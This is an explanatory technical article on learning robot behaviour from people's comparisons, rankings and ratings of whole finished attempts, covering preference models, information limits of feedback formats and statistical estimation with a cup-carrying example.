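# Episodic human feedback in imitation learning

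## What is episodic human feedback?

Episodic human feedback is a method for training a robot or another automatic system. The system attempts a whole task several times, and afterwards a person says which attempts were better. The person does not demonstrate the task or interrupt the attempts. A program uses these comparisons to estimate what the person wants and changes the system's behaviour to match. The system then makes new attempts for the person to judge. The method suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write it down as a formula, and may not be able to perform it themselves. Some researchers count it as a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns its behaviour from a teacher instead of a programmed score.

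A robot arm has to carry a full cup of water from a counter to a table. The *learner* is the system that controls the arm, and the *teacher* is the person whose judgment defines good carrying. Ten times a second, the learner receives the *state*, a description of the situation (the angles of the joints, the position and tilt of the cup), and sends the motors a command, the *action*. The learner's *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the grasp until the cup is on the table or the floor. A *rollout*, or trajectory, written τ, is the record of the episode's states and actions. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an episode, so a twenty-second attempt has a horizon of 200.

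### Why copied actions go wrong

The most direct way to teach the arm is to steer it by hand, say fifty times, and record every state and action. *Behaviour cloning* then applies ordinary supervised learning to the recordings, with each state as an input and the teacher's action as its label. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of ln π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, which means giving the teacher's actions a high probability. The policy's own actions never affect which states it sees during training.

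In use, a robot trained on demonstrations reaches states that the demonstrations don't contain. Suppose the arm grips a cup a few millimetres too high, and the cup hangs at a slight angle. The teacher always gripped it properly, so no demonstration contains that angle. The robot's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action leads to a state still further from the recordings. This is called *covariate shift*, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mismatch between the data a system is trained on and the data it receives in use. The problem dates back to the start of imitation learning. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau used recordings of human drivers to train a neural network to steer a van. Because the drivers never strayed far from their path, the recordings didn't show how to get back to it.

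*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how a cloned policy's mistakes compound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the teacher visited, it can make up to H²ε mistakes in an episode of H steps when it runs by itself. The bound has two factors of H because the first mistake can come at any step and can lead to mistakes at every step after it. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 40 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.2 if no mistake led to others. This is a worst case, but in some problems the growth is quadratic.

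Later theoretical work disagrees about how much of this to expect in practice. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic objective above need not get worse as the horizon grows. The result holds if the total reward of an episode stays within a fixed range, one rule of limited complexity governs all the steps, and this rule can represent the teacher's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, which used expert programs as teachers, performance did not get worse with longer episodes.

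A robot arm is a less favourable case, because its motor commands vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control tasks in which every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has a larger error in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor exponential in H. This holds even where the physical system is stable and disturbances die out by themselves. They also found that the problem can be avoided with policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies with a richer kind of randomness, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states.

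Not every remedy for covariate shift needs a person to watch the learner. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) shifted the robot's recorded position during training and let the policy find a path back to the demonstrated motion. This made policies more robust on 51 manipulation tasks without new demonstrations. Covariate shift is therefore a good reason to examine the learner's own behaviour, but it does not prove that a human has to do so. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, still lists covariate shift as a limitation of all variants of behaviour cloning.

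### Judging the learner's own attempts

In *interactive imitation learning*, the teacher reacts to what the learner does during training. The best-known method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and his co-authors introduced together with their account of the bound. The learner acts, an expert gives the correct action for every state the learner reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. The mistakes then grow in proportion to uHε, where u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the action only tilts a cup, u is small because the expert can right it, but if the cup spills, u is large and the guarantee loses much of its advantage.

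DAgger also asks a lot of a human expert, who would have to name ten correct motor commands for every second of movement. Episodic feedback asks only for a comparison of finished attempts. The definition comes from Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, a survey that set out to unify the field's vocabulary. Their starting point is that the objective of the task is unknown to the program, because it exists only "implicitly inside the teacher's mind". Feedback serves to estimate it. For the cup, the procedure runs like this:

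1. The learner carries the cup several times under its current policy. These rollouts are a sample of what the policy tends to do.
2. The teacher gives no feedback while an episode is running. In the survey's notation a switch, g, takes the value 1 at moments when feedback arrives and 0 otherwise, and it stays at 0 until the end.
3. With two or more rollouts complete, the teacher ranks them: the third run was best, then the first, then the second.
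4. A program estimates from the rankings how good any given way of carrying the cup is in the teacher's eyes.
5. An optimisation method, for instance reinforcement learning (improvement by trial and error against a numerical score) or path planning, looks for a policy that does well on this estimate.
6. The new policy produces new rollouts, and the teacher ranks those. The loop ends when the teacher is content or the behaviour stops improving.

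The quantity behind all this has a simple form. Let U(τ) be the *utility* of a rollout, meaning how good it is in the teacher's eyes. The same policy will not always produce the same rollout, since the cup may be fuller one day or stand in a different place, so the objective is an average over the rollouts that the policy produces:

J(π) = E[U(τ)], with τ drawn from the rollouts of π.

Celemin and colleagues minimise a cost. Much of the literature, including *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), maximises expected utility instead, which differs only in sign. If the utilities were visible, one could estimate the expected utility by running the policy n times and taking the mean, (U(τ₁) + … + U(τₙ))/n. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an estimate of an average from a random sample.

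But the teacher ranks the runs without giving their utilities. Three runs with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 have a mean of about 0.83. If the last run ended with the cup on the floor and a utility of −3, the mean would be −0.4, but the teacher's ranking would be the same. Estimating J from rankings therefore requires an assumption about how differences in utility affect people's choices. The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference in utility between two rollouts into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The teacher must also be able to compare the runs. Wirth and colleagues point out that a single utility scale is guaranteed to exist only if every pair of rollouts can be compared, and a fast run that spills three drops may be hard to compare with a slow, dry one.

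Sources differ slightly on what counts as episodic feedback. Celemin and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as an example, but people in that line of work usually compare segments cut from longer episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a type of feedback has "episode" granularity only if it requires whole episodes. The stricter definition is more useful here because a verdict on a two-second clip narrows down which actions the person liked in a way that a verdict on a whole episode does not.

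### Per-step feedback and the four kinds of signal

The alternative is *per-step feedback*. The teacher watches the arm move and reacts at a particular moment, for example by pressing a "bad" button when the arm swings round too fast. The program can then link the signal to the actions of that moment, allowing for the teacher's reaction time. With episodic feedback, a teacher who prefers the second run to the first doesn't indicate which actions made it better. The reason may have been its smoother start or its gentler landing. Working out which steps deserve the credit is the *credit assignment* problem, and with episodic feedback the program has to solve all of it. But the teacher never has to react in real time, and can judge an early movement knowing how the episode ended.

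Timing is one way to sort human feedback. Celemin and colleagues sort it mainly by content, with two questions. Does the teacher comment on how good the behaviour was, or on which action the learner should take? And is the comment absolute, or relative to something else the learner did? The answers give four kinds of signal, shown here with the cup:

| | Absolute feedback | Relative feedback |
|---|---|---|
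| **About quality** | Reinforcements: "that was good", "that was bad" | Preferences: "the second run was better than the first" |
| **About actions** | Absolute corrections: the teacher takes hold of the arm and shows the right movement | Relative corrections: "a bit slower than that" |

Rankings of finished rollouts are preferences given per episode, so they belong in the top right-hand cell. Preferences can also be given per step, as when a person compares two possible actions in a single state. Feedback per episode can also be absolute, as when a person gives each finished run a mark out of ten.

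Feedback in the bottom row requires the teacher to know more about the task, and it can be hard to interpret. "A bit slower" gives a direction but not an amount, yet many methods turn such a remark into one exact target action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) proposes treating it as a set of acceptable actions, which later corrections shrink. The paper places this idea between behaviour cloning, which has a single right answer for each state, and learning from pairwise preferences. The table's categories are therefore less distinct than they appear.

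### A forerunner from the 1990s

People were judging whole performances well before anyone spoke of episodic feedback. Celemin and colleagues date early work on *interactive evolutionary computation* to the 1990s. In this method, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, drops the weak ones, and recombines and mutates the rest to form the next generation. A person watches each candidate perform and gives it the fitness score that determines whether it survives, which a formula would normally calculate. By the early 2000s, researchers had used this method for graphic art, music, industrial design, images of faces and robot control.

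This method closely resembles the cup-carrying loop, since a person judges whole rollouts and those judgments shape the next generation. The basic version lacks step 4, however. It uses the scores directly for selection and keeps nothing that could assess a new candidate without the person. Someone therefore has to evaluate every generation, and because people tire, populations have to stay small. Some researchers later fitted a function to the user's preferences to reduce the number of evaluations, which makes the two methods even more similar. In robotics, the approach became less popular during the 2010s as interest moved to methods modelled on reinforcement learning.

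### Is it imitation learning?

Most papers on this procedure call it *preference-based reinforcement learning* or *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rather than "imitation learning". According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced the preference-based setting in 2011, and the term "RLHF" appeared about ten years later, at first for the same idea. Usage is still loose, and many authors cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as a founding work of RLHF, though it used the term preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues now treat RLHF as the broader category, which also includes corrections, numerical scores and comments in ordinary language. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) studies comparisons of trajectories that arrive only after an episode ends, and classifies them as preference-based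 reinforcement learning without mentioning imitation as an alternative.

Learning from episodic feedback can be called imitation learning because its knowledge comes from a teacher. Celemin and colleagues define imitation learning as all machine learning that trains sequential decision-making systems with a teacher's input as the source of knowledge. A ranking counts as such input. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) also presents learning from preferences as having grown out of imitation learning. It compares the teacher to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete reach a level that the coach could not demonstrate.

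Learning from preferences is also mathematically related to *inverse reinforcement learning*, an established branch of imitation learning that infers a demonstrator's reward from demonstrations. Wirth and colleagues observe that one can treat each demonstration as a trajectory that the expert prefers to all others. Methods that learn a utility from preferences can therefore also solve inverse reinforcement learning problems, and many inverse reinforcement learning methods can be adapted to explicit preferences.

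The label does not fit the plain meaning of "imitation", because a teacher who ranks cup-carrying runs shows the learner nothing to imitate. Celemin and colleagues concede that evaluative feedback does not fully fit the literal sense of "imitation learning". Foster and colleagues define imitation learning as emulating an expert by learning from demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also exclude any further contact with the expert after the demonstrations are collected, which would rule out DAgger as well. Kaufmann and colleagues leave imitation learning out of their survey of RLHF because it does not collect feedback interactively. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) does include preferences, but places them towards the end of the spectrum where the robot explores by itself, much as in classical reinforcement learning.

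"Preference-based reinforcement learning" describes the mechanics better than "imitation learning" does, because the learner finds new behaviour by trying things out and the human only says which result was better. The definition of imitation learning that includes rankings is also very broad. If writing a text word by word counts as a sequence of decisions, the definition would cover most of RLHF, including the training of chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers. The imitation label does fit the problem setting, in which no reward function exists and only a teacher can judge what counts as good.

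The word "imitation" suggests that the teacher's skill limits the learner's. Wirth and colleagues say that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert's trajectories, because the expert supplies all of them. In episodic feedback, the learner supplies the trajectories and the teacher only judges them, so the teacher's skill at the task need not be the limit. For example, a teacher with shaky hands can still tell which of two runs is steadier.

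## What can a person be asked about finished rollouts?

The simplest question to ask a teacher is which of two finished rollouts was better. For example, the teacher watches a robot arm carry a cup twice, perhaps on video, and picks the better run. Other formats ask for the best of several runs, a complete ranking, how strongly the teacher prefers one run to another, or a score for each run. The formats differ in how much effort they take and how much information the answers can convey.

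Information theory measures this amount in bits. A question with n possible answers yields at most log₂ n bits, so a choice between two runs yields at most one. Here are the limits for the main formats, with batches of four where a format allows more than two rollouts:

| What the person does | Rollouts watched | Possible answers | Most an answer can convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
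| Picks the better of two, or "about equal" | 2 | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Picks the best of four | 4 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Picks the top two of four, in no order | 4 | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Ranks all four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Sets a slider with 21 positions between two | 2 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Rates one rollout on five levels | 1 | 5 | 2.3 bits |

An answer conveys the maximum amount of information only if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand and the teacher makes no mistakes. Working out what a real answer conveys requires a model of how people choose.

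### Choosing between two rollouts

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers rollout τ₁ to rollout τ₂:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp U(τ₁) / (exp U(τ₁) + exp U(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂))))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to". Suppose a smooth cup run has a utility of 2, a jerky one has 1, and one that spills some water has 0. The smooth run beats the jerky one with probability 0.73 and the spilling one with probability 0.88. The jerky run also beats the spilling one with probability 0.73, because only the difference in utility matters. Two runs of equal utility each win half the time.

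Under this model, most answers convey much less than one bit. If two utilities are known to differ by 1 and either is equally likely to be higher, the teacher's choice conveys only 0.16 bits about which one is. With a difference of 2, it conveys 0.47 bits. The teacher's choice between two nearly identical runs is close to random.

Many interfaces therefore add a third answer, "about equal". *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) extended the choice model to include it. One simple way is to subtract a threshold from the difference in utility before applying the formula, so that the teacher picks a run only if its lead is large enough to notice. With a threshold of 0.5, the teacher prefers the smooth run with probability 0.62, prefers the jerky one with probability 0.18, and calls them equal with probability 0.20.

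An "about equal" answer is informative because it indicates that the two rollouts have similar utilities. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested this in simulations with 100 artificial teachers, comparing a version of the program that learned from these answers with one that discarded them. Learning from them gave better results in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth.

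"Cannot tell" is a different answer, although an interface may offer a single button for both. The teacher may not have seen whether the cup spilled, or may find the two runs impossible to compare. Neither case implies that the utilities are close, so the program should discard the answer. (Some interfaces avoid the second case by asking separately about named qualities such as speed and spillage.)

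### Choosing from a batch and ranking it

When the teacher picks the best of K rollouts, the usual model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each rollout τ a probability of winning proportional to exp U(τ). In the example, the smooth run wins with probability 0.67, the jerky one with 0.24 and the spilling one with 0.09. The teacher's choice ranks the winner above each of the others but does not order the losers. A teacher can also mark the top m rollouts without ordering them, and some training methods use these marks directly as a signal.

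A full ranking orders the whole batch. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats it as a series of best-of-K choices: the person picks the best rollout, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. If τ₁ is ranked first and τ_K last, the probability of the ranking is a product with one factor for each choice:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ … ≻ τ_K) = ∏ₖ exp U(τₖ) / (exp U(τₖ) + … + exp U(τ_K))

For the three cup runs, the first factor is 0.67. The second, for the choice between the jerky run and the spilling one, is 0.73, and the last is always 1 because only one run is left. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.49, so a teacher who matches the model gets at least one position wrong in about half of rankings of these runs. With two rollouts, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

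*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) also mentions an alternative to Plackett–Luce, the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking falls with its distance from one central order. But Plackett–Luce assigns each rollout a utility, which the learner needs here.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, had 14 people teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot to make happy, sad or angry gestures. On each screen, participants played three behaviours and dragged them into order. The researchers chose three because human working memory is limited. A ranking of three conveys at most 2.6 bits, compared with 4.6 for a ranking of four. After a pilot study, the researchers added a box marked "Favorite" because people wanted to refer back to behaviours from earlier screens.

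A program can also split a ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. A ranking of four gives six pairs, but they carry less than six bits of information because some follow from others. If the first run beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. Treating the pairs as independent ignores this. In the example, three independent comparisons would have a 13% probability of forming a circle, which a ranking can't contain. For instance, the smooth run could beat the jerky one, the jerky one could beat the spilling one, and the spilling one could beat the smooth one.

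In practice, it may not matter much whether a ranking is used whole, with Plackett–Luce, or split into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with rankings of three, four or five items. No people took part. A vision-language model, an AI model that processes images and text, ranked single camera images by how far the task had progressed. With five training runs per setting, no difference between the two methods remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

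Longer rankings didn't reliably help either. Each method asked the same number of questions, so a ranking of five could convey up to 6.9 bits, compared with one bit for a pair. On the door-closing task, the policy trained on rankings of five with Plackett–Luce succeeded 54% of the time, against 39% for simple pairs. On the drawer task, simple pairs reached 89% and the best Plackett–Luce setting 86%. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, and the comparisons were between images rather than rollouts. Still, the results show that a format's theoretical capacity is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it will perform.

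### A slider for the strength of a preference

A person can be asked how strongly they prefer one rollout to another, which a simple choice between the two doesn't show. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people answer with a slider from −1 (a strong preference for one rollout) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (a strong preference for the other).

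In their model, the slider position is proportional to the difference in utility, until the difference is so large that the person pushes the slider to the end. That point varies from person to person, so the program estimates it together with the utilities. The model then adds random noise and rounds the result to the nearest slider step. A slider with only the positions −1, 0 and 1 is equivalent to the choice with an "about equal" option.

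If a person's answers contain no noise, choosing the first rollout shows only that U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) is at least zero. A slider position between the ends gives the value of that difference, up to a scale shared by all of that person's answers, so it rules out many more utility functions.

Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider with scripted teachers in a driving simulation. Each teacher's utility was a weighted sum of ten measured features of the drive, and the program had to estimate the weights. After 20 randomly chosen questions, agreement between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the three-answer choice. When the program picked informative questions, agreement rose to 0.86 and 0.77. The scripted teachers answered according to the model that the program assumed, which favours any method built on that model.

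In two follow-up studies, with 18 and 14 people, participants watched videos of a robot serving a drink and answered ten questions in each format. The program then predicted ten further answers better after learning from slider answers, but those further answers were also slider positions. When participants rated the motion predicted to be best for them, Wilde and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats. Participants found the three-answer choice slightly easier to use, and they didn't find the slider more expressive.

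The noise in people's answers helps to explain this. The slider in these studies had 21 positions, so an answer could in theory convey 4.4 bits. But pilot trials suggested that people's answers scattered around the model's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.35, or three and a half slider steps. If the true positions are spread evenly along the bar, noise of that size leaves less than one bit per answer. Reducing the same noisy answer to a plain choice would lose still more information, so the slider keeps some advantage, but far less than its 21 positions suggest.

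### What relative answers leave out

Choices, rankings and slider positions all compare rollouts with each other. If a robot arm spills a cup in all four rollouts, the one with the smallest spill still comes first. Celemin and colleagues point out that a rollout ranked best in one batch may rank low against later rollouts.

The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas depend only on differences between utilities. Adding a constant c to every utility multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels. Each possible answer therefore has the same probability whether the runs have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 or −8, −9 and −10, so collecting more answers does not help tell the two cases apart. A slider has the same limitation, since its position also depends on a difference.

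A constant added to every rollout's utility raises the objective J(π) by the same amount for every policy, so the program can find the best policy without knowing the constant. The constant does matter for decisions that need an absolute standard, such as whether the arm is good enough to carry a cup in someone's kitchen. One partial remedy is to include in every batch a familiar run that the teacher considers just acceptable. Any run that ranks above it is then probably acceptable too.

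The size of the differences in utility is less of a problem, because it affects how often the teacher prefers the run with lower utility. Doubling all the utilities in the example raises the smooth run's chance of being preferred to the jerky one from 0.73 to 0.88. But a large difference in this model can mean either that the teacher cares a great deal or that the teacher judges very consistently, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

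### Rating each rollout by itself

A teacher can rate a single rollout, for example from 0 to 4. Four rollouts with spilled cups can all get a 0, whereas a ranking can't show that all four failed. Ratings also allow comparisons between rollouts that the teacher never saw together, so a rollout rated 3 on Monday counts as better than one rated 1 on Friday. A program can turn ratings into a partial ranking, but it can't recover the ratings from a ranking.

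Ratings have their own drawbacks. Two rollouts with the same rating are unranked, even if the teacher would prefer one of them. The teacher also has to use the scale consistently, and a 3 may come to mean something different as the learner improves. Sources disagree about which format is easier for people. Celemin and colleagues say that relative feedback takes less mental effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people reported less effort with ratings than with preferences.

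Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, studied the case in which the learner gets one score from 0 to K−1 at the end of each episode. They describe a rollout by a list of known features, φ(τ), and give each score i its own unknown weights, wᵢ. The probability that the rollout gets score i is then

P(score = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ))

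Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It finds the weights that make all the scores so far most probable.
2. It uses these weights to predict the average score of any rollout, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as scores accumulate, and the total can't exceed K−1.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted average score, including the bonus. The bonus guards against giving up too early on behaviour that the program has underestimated.
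4. It runs this policy for one episode and receives a new score.

Elahi and colleagues proved a bound on the algorithm's *regret*, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best possible average score. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode. The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the probability of each action leading to each state, which is rarely known for a real robot. Maximising the average score also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so that going from 0 to 1 counts as much as going from 2 to 3. A teacher who gives 0 for a broken cup and 1 for a few spilled drops may not consider those two improvements equal.

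The experiments used a program in place of a person. On an eight-by-eight grid, the learner had to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. A rule gave more points for more coins and the lowest score for ending on the dangerous square. The researchers fitted their rating model to this rule and drew the scores from the fitted model. With either four or six rating levels, the learner found a good policy over 6,000 episodes, though it learned more slowly when they replaced some of the scores with random ones. This shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that people rate in this way, and few people would rate 6,000 episodes.

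Kharyal and colleagues' method, *Ranked Return Regression* (R4), uses only the order of the rating levels, not their spacing. It trains a reward model that scores each step of a rollout and adds up the scores, with later steps counting slightly less. Each round of training takes one rollout from each rating level and ranks the rollouts by their predicted totals, starting from 0 for the lowest. Training reduces the loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the ratings. If three rollouts have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

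Ordinary ranks are unsuitable for this kind of training because they change in jumps. A small change in the reward model usually doesn't affect them, so they don't show which way to adjust it. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which approximate the ordinary ones but change smoothly. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, with error-free ratings and accurate soft ranks, the loss is lowest for exactly those reward models that put the levels in the right order. As a result, R4 discards part of what makes ratings absolute, because adding ten points to every rollout's reward leaves the loss the same. It can still compare rollouts that the teacher judged at different times.

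Most of the experiments used scripted ratings computed from the simulator's score. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, the researchers compared R4 with an older rating method and three methods that learn from pairs. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three tasks and reached a significantly higher final score on four tasks. Every method received the same number of answers, but each comparison involves two clips, so the methods based on pairs needed twice as much viewing. The clips were segments of episodes. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing clips, but it did about as well without them on two of three tasks.

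In a further experiment, eight people, most with a background in computing or AI, rated recorded clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a simulated one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose how many rating levels to use and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips that the simulator scored about the same. With 100 ratings per person and task, policies trained with R4 averaged 1,410 on the hopping task, against 724 for the older rating method. On the reaching task, where scores are negative, R4 averaged −28 and the older method −45.

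These differences are large for so few ratings, and the ratings came from real people, each with their own scale. In the reaching task the clips were whole episodes, as episodic feedback requires, but the hopping clips were cut at 200 steps. The human experiment compared only two ways of learning from ratings, so all the evidence that R4 can do better than learning from pairs comes from scripted teachers, which don't tire or change their scale.

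## How do rankings of sampled rollouts estimate the objective?

If the teacher's utilities were visible, a program could estimate the objective J(π) by averaging them over N rollouts. The typical error of this Monte Carlo estimate is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of utility across rollouts. If σ is 1, four rollouts give a typical error of 0.5 and a hundred give 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The horizon affects the error only through σ, which may be larger for long episodes.

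A program that has only rankings can count how often the teacher ranks one policy's rollouts above another's. It can also fit a utility function to these rankings and average its values over new rollouts.

### Counting wins between two policies

The *win rate* of a policy π against another policy π′ is the probability that the teacher prefers a random rollout of π to a random rollout of π′. With n rollouts sampled from each policy, the share of π's wins among all n² pairs estimates this probability. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) uses this estimate, called the Mann–Whitney statistic, and counts half a win for each policy when two rollouts cannot be compared.

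Suppose a robot arm carries a cup three times under its old policy and three times under a new one. The teacher ranks all six runs together, and the new runs come first, second and fourth. The first two each beat all three old runs, and the fourth-place run beats two of them. The new policy therefore wins 8 of the 9 new-old pairs, an estimated win rate of 0.89.

Six runs are too few for eight wins out of nine to be decisive. If the two policies were equally good, the new runs would be equally likely to take any of the 20 possible sets of three places in the ranking. Two of these sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, give at least eight wins, so a result at least this good would happen by chance 10% of the time. Even nine wins out of nine would happen by chance 5% of the time.

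*Hoeffding's inequality*, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, shows how many comparisons a precise estimate needs. If W is the true win rate and Ŵ the estimate from n independent comparisons, then

P(|Ŵ − W| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Estimating the true win rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 comparisons, the smallest number that brings the right-hand side down to 0.05 or less when ε is 0.1. Estimating it to within 0.05 takes 738. The inequality is conservative because it holds for every win rate and sample size. When the win rate is near one half, the normal approximation gives about 96 comparisons for a margin of 0.1.

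Ranking many rollouts together produces many pairs, but these add less precision than independent pairs would because they share rollouts. In the cup example, the nine pairs come from only six runs, and one lucky run affects three of them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues apply the same inequality with n as the number of rollouts per policy, because the n² pairs contain only 2n independent rollouts. With 185 rollouts from each policy there are 34,225 pairs, but the guaranteed precision is the same as with 185 separate comparisons.

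### When the win rate and the average disagree

The objective is average utility, and even a perfectly known win rate can rank policies differently because it ignores the size of each win or loss. Suppose a cautious policy always carries the cup and earns a utility of 5. A fast policy earns 6 in 60% of episodes, but drops the cup and earns 0 in the rest. The fast policy wins 60% of comparisons by 1 and loses the others by 5, so its average utility is only 3.6.

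This calculation assumes a teacher who always picks the better run. A teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model sometimes picks the worse one, mostly when the difference is small. The fast policy then wins only 73% of the comparisons in which it leads by 1, and its overall win rate falls to 0.44, so the win rate and the average favour the same policy. The win rate depends less on the size of the differences when the teacher is more consistent. Doubling all the utilities, which makes the teacher more consistent in this model, raises the fast policy's win rate to 0.53, and the two measures disagree again.

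Win rates can also go round in a circle, even if the teacher's utilities are perfectly consistent. Adding a third, uneven policy to the example shows how:

| Policy | Utility of its rollouts | Average utility | Which policy it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Always 5 | 5.0 | Uneven, in 60% of comparisons |
| Fast | 6 in 60% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 3.6 | Cautious, in 60% |
| Uneven | 7 in 40% of episodes, otherwise 4 | 5.2 | Fast, in 64% |

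The averages put the uneven policy first, but the win rates don't produce a ranking. Busa-Fekete and colleagues address this with a method from the theory of elections, ranking each policy by the number of rivals it beats. In the table, every policy beats one rival, so they all tie. The researchers also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, there is a strategy that wins at least as often as it loses against any other policy. To follow it, the learner may have to pick one of several policies at random before each episode.

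Their training method uses win rates to choose between candidate policies. An evolutionary search proposes seven candidates at a time and needs the best three as parents of the next generation. To find them, the program holds a *race*:

1. Each candidate whose position is still in doubt performs another episode.
2. The program compares the new rollouts with those of the other candidates and updates the estimated win rates, each with a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.
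3. It settles a pairing once the whole range of plausible win rates lies above or below one half.
4. The race ends when the settled pairings determine the best three, or when the candidates reach a limit on rollouts, which never exceeded 100 each in the experiments.

Clear differences therefore need few rollouts, and the program spends most of them on close pairings.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy chose a drug dose each month for six months. Higher doses shrank the tumour but were more toxic. A fixed rule supplied the preferences in place of a doctor. It ranked any patient who survived above one who died. It ranked one survivor above another only if the first patient's worst toxicity and final tumour size were both no greater than the second's. All other pairs were incomparable. The researchers trained each method on up to 10,000 simulated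 episodes and tested the resulting policies on 300 virtual patients.

In a version of the simulation with a lower risk of death, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the methods trained on a numerical reward, but earned no more of that reward than random or fixed doses did. The reward deducted an arbitrary 60 points for a death, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward did not express the real objective. The result supports using comparisons to avoid such numbers. However, the preference rule gave survival absolute priority, so the methods trained on it unsurprisingly did well on survival.

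No person could compare rollouts from thousands of episodes, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to make some of the comparisons for the expert. This is much like what a fitted utility function does.

### Fitting a utility function

The simplest fitted utility function is a weighted sum of measured features, such as the millilitres spilled and the seconds taken:

Û(τ) = w·φ(τ)

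Here φ(τ) is the list of features of a rollout and w is the list of weights. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the weights that make the teacher's actual answers most probable. If τ⁺ is the rollout that the teacher preferred in a comparison and τ⁻ is the other one, the Bradley–Terry model leads to maximising this sum over all comparisons:

Σ ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(Û(τ⁺) − Û(τ⁻))))]

The program then runs the policy N more times and averages the fitted utilities:

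Ĵ(π) = (Û(τ₁) + … + Û(τ_N)) / N

Nobody has to watch these new rollouts. The program can also score many policies with the same function, whereas measuring a win rate requires the teacher to compare every new pair of policies.

Suppose the teacher compares ten pairs of cup runs that differ only in that one run spills a millilitre more. The teacher prefers the drier run eight times. These answers are most probable if the model gives the drier run a 0.8 probability of being preferred, which requires a difference in utility of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Each spilled millilitre therefore lowers utility by 1.39, and a policy that spills half a millilitre on average scores 0.69 less than one that never spills. If the teacher had preferred the drier run all ten times, no finite weight would be best, because a larger weight would always make those answers more probable. Programs usually add a penalty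 on large weights to prevent this.

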